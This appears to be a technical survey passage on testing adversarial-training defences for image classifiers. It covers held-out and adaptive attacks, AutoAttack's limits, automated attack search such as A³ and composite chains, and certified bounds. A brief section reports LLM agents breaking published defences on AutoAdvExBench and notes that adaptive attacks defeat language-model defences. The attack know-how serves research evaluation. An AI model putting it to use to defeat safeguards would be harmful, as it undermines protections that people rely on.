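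Training on every attacker in the list doesn't remove the conflict. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to different types of perturbation must trade off in a simple statistical setting. The 21-attack matrix from Wang and colleagues also contains many such conflicts. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, robust accuracy reached only 50%, partly because of gradient masking.

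Attackers who differ only in what they know about the model are easier to handle than attackers who make different kinds of change to the input. When only knowledge differs, a strong white-box attack can be used to estimate the model's worst-case accuracy against all of them, so the designer doesn't have to weight one attacker against another. Maximising that worst-case accuracy may still sacrifice some accuracy against the attacker the model actually faces. When the kinds of change differ, there is no such common test, so the designer has to decide how much robustness to one kind is worth relative to another.

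## Testing a tuned defence with attacks the search did not use

Every attack in the reward takes only one form during the search, with a particular loss function and number of steps. The finished network therefore needs to be tested with attacks that were not used in training or in the search.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the threat model before the search starts. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false.
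2. Choose three separate attacks. The training attack might be PGD-10 with the cross-entropy loss. The scoring attack should use a different loss. The held-out attack stays unused until the end.
3. Split the images three ways. On CIFAR-10, the target networks could train on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the search could use the other 5,000 for rewards and for choosing checkpoints. The 10,000 test images wait for the final test.
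4. Fix the search budget in advance, count the runs that tune the controller, and give the baseline the same amount.
5. When the search ends, freeze the settings and train new networks from seeds that the search didn't use, for example five with the tuned settings and five with the baseline's.
6. Attack all ten networks with the held-out attack once, and report every result as well as the averages. An average could hide one masked network among five.

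Pan and Yao measured a standard deviation of 0.34 points across runs of PGD training. If the runs being compared vary as much, five seeds per method are enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

Testing once means that researchers don't change the defence after seeing the result. They can still try as many attacks as they like in this last step, because an adversarial example against a deterministic network is a real failure however long it took to find. But if they adjust the settings and test again, the held-out attack becomes a scoring attack, one used to tune the defence. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

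They also recommend combining several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. Suppose there are ten test images, and one attack fools images 1 to 4 while another fools images 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 60% against the first attack and 50% against the second, but only 20% against the two combined, because together they fool eight images.

The report should describe the exact test, because small shortcuts change the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened AutoAttack that, among other changes, leaves out FAB and runs 40 steps instead of 100. Its robust accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper runs the same shortened test on its baselines, so its own comparisons are fair. But half a point is more than CAS gained over random sampling on CIFAR-10, so comparing results from a shortened test with leaderboard figures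 could make a defence look better by that much when it isn't.

### Adaptive attacks and thirteen published defences

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues explain in their guidelines that running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because those settings were tuned against older defences and may work badly against a new one.

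Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. This shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers can miss major weaknesses. It doesn't show how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

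For each defence, the researchers read the paper and code, guessed why the paper's own attack might have failed, and built a loss function that gradient descent could optimise more easily. If the resulting attack failed, they used what they had learned to revise the loss. The final attacks were simpler than those in the defence papers and used only known techniques.

Some of the original attacks had optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised the loss without fooling the network. Others had used gradients where a query attack would have worked better. Three of the thirteen defences had been combined with adversarial training, but the training attack didn't reliably find adversarial examples. The same problem applies to controllers that choose the training attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training in this way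 were less robust than adversarial training alone.

In October 2025, researchers reported a similar pattern for language models, where defences that had done well against fixed attacks often failed against adaptive ones.

Adversarial training tuned by a controller still produces an ordinary network, with no unusual component for an attacker to target. Adapting the attack therefore mostly means working out which weaknesses in the scoring attack the search could have exploited. If the scoring attack used the cross-entropy loss, the final attack should try other losses, as Hitaj and colleagues did in effect when they rescaled GAIRAT's logits. If the scoring attack took ten steps, the final attack should take hundreds, from several starting points. If the search tried settings that can cause gradient masking, such as a small β in TRADES, the final test should include attacks that don't use gradients.

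### Why AutoAttack is only a minimum

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so it can't adapt to a particular defence. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude networks from RobustBench if their gradients are generally zero, if they behave randomly, or if they solve an optimisation problem for each input. Standard attacks often fail on such networks even when the networks aren't robust.

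AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that meets these conditions. One of the thirteen defences above keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradients nearly useless. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that uses the FOSC and the difference between white-box and black-box results to check for masking before it attacks. It then tests each network under several norms.

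AutoAttack also stops being a held-out attack once someone uses it to choose between settings. Jia and colleagues did this on a small scale when they picked LAS-AT's reward weights. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for the usual ℓ∞ budget, from 2018 to 2024, all with AutoAttack scores. If researchers keep and publish the variants that score best, the whole field is running a larger search against AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues name over-adaptation to AutoAttack as a risk and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations.

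Early leaders that used adversarial training show little sign of this problem. An additional attack with several target classes lowered the top three CIFAR-10 scores of early 2021 by at most 0.06 points. This is reassuring about those models, but the additional attack was also a gradient method.

### Searching for the attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automate part of the work by searching over combinations of known techniques. Their tool, A³, has three kinds of building block:

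- eight attack algorithms and their settings, including PGD, C&W and the four in AutoAttack;
- loss functions, with or without a target class;
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with an approximation.

A³ first looks for changes to the network that help a standard attack. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images and keeps the best quarter, repeating this with twice as many images each time until one attack is left. Each later round searches for an attack on the images that are still classified correctly, so three rounds give a sequence of three attacks.

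Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where ε is 4/255 for the "largest activations" network and about 8/255 for the others:

| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| The same AWP network with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |
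| Largest activations only, adversarially trained | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| Detector that rejects suspicious images | 77.64 | 39.54 |

On ten of the 24 defences, A³ lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. But on five leading adversarially trained models, their results never differed by more than 0.08 points. This supports using AutoAttack for networks trained in a fairly standard way, though less strongly than it appears to, because every attack A³ found for those five was a variant of the PGD method already in AutoAttack.

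A³'s time limit can matter as much as its search space. When A³ had up to 3 seconds per image, the adversarially trained "largest activations" network appeared to have 63.56% robust accuracy. Raising the limit to 30 seconds reduced that to 17.70%, but the search took 26 hours and the attack another 38.

The attacks that A³ selected used cross-entropy less often than losses based on the difference between class scores. Yao and colleagues suggest that training with cross-entropy can make a network resistant to attacks that use cross-entropy, but not necessarily to others. This is a good reason to use different losses for the training and scoring attacks.

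Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, run attacks in a chain, each starting from the altered image the previous one produced. A projection keeps the total change within the budget. They have 32 basic operations, including one that does nothing. For ℓ∞ attacks, each link is one of seven operations, with eight options for its budget and eight for its number of steps. A chain of three therefore has (7 × 8 × 8)³ combinations, or about 90 million.

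The best chains were slightly stronger than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and clearly stronger on ImageNet:

| Target | AutoAttack (%) | Composite attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 49.25 | 49.18 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.28 | 51.10 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 40.03 | 38.21 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 21.54 | 19.27 |

Mao and colleagues also attacked two defences for telling birds from bicycles, with no limit on how much the attacks could change the image. Both defences had close to 100% accuracy under each single attack, but almost 0% when the attacks ran in sequence. Mao and colleagues describe this as severe overfitting to single attacks. Part of the drop may instead be because their chosen sequence adds fog twice, which alters the image more than one fog attack does.

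The attack chain found by reinforcement learning left 51.44% robust accuracy after five GPU days of search, while the one found by the genetic algorithm NSGA-II left 49.18% after three. Random search left 52.09%, but it had only 100 trials and 8 hours.

Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) tuned a single attack in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so one run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. They searched over two losses, two families of optimiser, four ways of changing the step size, and the numerical settings of each. They tuned on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of nine robust models and tested on another 1,000.

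On the tuning images, the best combination left an average robust accuracy of 64%, the same as the average of AutoAttack's published figures for the nine models. The worst left 96%. Every combination with the cross-entropy loss left at least 83%, while those with the other loss left 68% or less. A badly chosen attack can therefore overstate robustness by 30 points even when nothing is wrong with the networks' gradients.

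### Attacks built by language-model agents

Language models can now attempt the work that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

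The agent works in four stages: it gets the defended network to run, makes it differentiable, attacks it with FGSM, and then extends the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Many attempts failed on old or awkward code before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library. When the gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right fix.

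In the July 2025 conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues raised the best score on published defences from 21% to 37% by combining several agents.

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken (%) | Published defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Language models have improved a great deal since then, so agents can probably do better now than these scores suggest. *Claudini*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that agents discovered attack algorithms for language models that outperform earlier published ones.

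Adding an agent to the final test would be cheap. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about small differences between tuned networks. Its designers deliberately included only a few variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. The success criterion is also too coarse to detect small differences. A network with 86% clean accuracy counts as broken only if its robust accuracy falls below 43%, so an attack that lowered it from 52% to 48% would count as a failure, even though most controllers gained less than four points.

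### Changing the scoring attack during the search

If the search can exploit a fixed scoring attack, an obvious remedy is to change or strengthen the attack as the search proceeds. The search could draw an attack at random for each evaluation, or occasionally run a tool such as A³ against the leading networks and add the attacks that the tool finds to those used for scoring.

This makes it harder for a setting to win by defeating one attack. Suppose again that one setting in 100 defeats the scoring attack, so that 200 random trials have an 87% chance of including one. If one setting in 100 also defeated a second attack, independently of the first, only one in 10,000 would defeat both, and the chance would fall to 2%. Real weaknesses are not independent, because a network with misleading gradients may resist many gradient attacks at once. Adding an attack that uses a different loss or no gradients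 should therefore help more than adding another version of PGD. For example, C&W would have exposed much of GAIRAT's weakness, and Square Attack would have exposed the masked TRADES networks.

The extra computing time depends on how often the attack changes. A³'s search took an average of 656 minutes per model on the five leading adversarially trained models. Repeating it for all 200 networks in a tuning search would take about 2,200 hours, compared with 870 hours to train 200 ResNet-18 networks. Repeating it after every 20 networks would take about 110 hours, adding 13% to the training time. The A³ timings come from larger networks, so its search should take less time on a ResNet-18.

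The search also has to re-score the best settings so far whenever the attack changes, because scores from different attacks aren't comparable. A reinforcement learning controller has to update its baseline too. Suppose the baseline stays at 50% when a new attack lowers every network's score by four points. A setting that would have scored 52% now scores 48%, so REINFORCE makes it less likely even though it is better than average. Changing the attack also makes the controller's rewards even less stable.

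Adding attacks can shrink the gap G between measured and true robustness, but only as far as the available attacks allow. If 𝒜 is the set of all attacks that the search could ever use, then

$$T(a)\ \le\ S_{\mathcal A}(a)\ \le\ S_t(a)$$

where T is true robust accuracy, S_t is the score under the attacks used so far, and S_𝒜 is the score if every attack in 𝒜 had its turn. The search can close the gap on the right but not the one on the left.

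Yao and colleagues call A³'s search space "inherently incomplete", and they tested the effect of an omission by removing a query attack known to reduce one defence's accuracy to 0.16%. The best replacement A³ could assemble reduced that accuracy to 2.31%, which is close. Against another defence, however, A³ reduced accuracy only to 3.07%, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed by hand reduced it to 0%.

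Changing the scoring attack during the search also leaves fewer attacks for the final test. If the search uses all of AutoAttack and A³, neither is held out, and a person or an agent must design a new attack for the final test. It may take less compute to keep a fixed scoring attack for most of the search and apply stronger ones only to the leading networks.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter the network's answer on a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof. If one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first is definitely more robust on those images. If the certificates are valid, a search also can't inflate certified accuracy through gradient masking.

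Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are usually too far apart to rank tuned networks. If 20% of images are certified and 50% are still classified correctly under attack, the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between, so these figures can't show which of two settings is better when the true difference is one or two points. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds out of RobustBench because the bounds are too loose, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification.

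Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify larger networks, illustrates the problem. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. If the winning class has probability p, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p at 0.99, R is 0.58. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times as large. More noise would increase R for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. And the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.

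*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that smoothing takes a lot of computation and that its certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible changes. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

Certified accuracy could replace the scoring attack in a reward, but the search would then favour networks that are easy to certify, which aren't necessarily the most robust. A certificate also covers only its own threat model. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which was designed to get past certified defences by making changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural. The network is fooled even though the proof remains correct.
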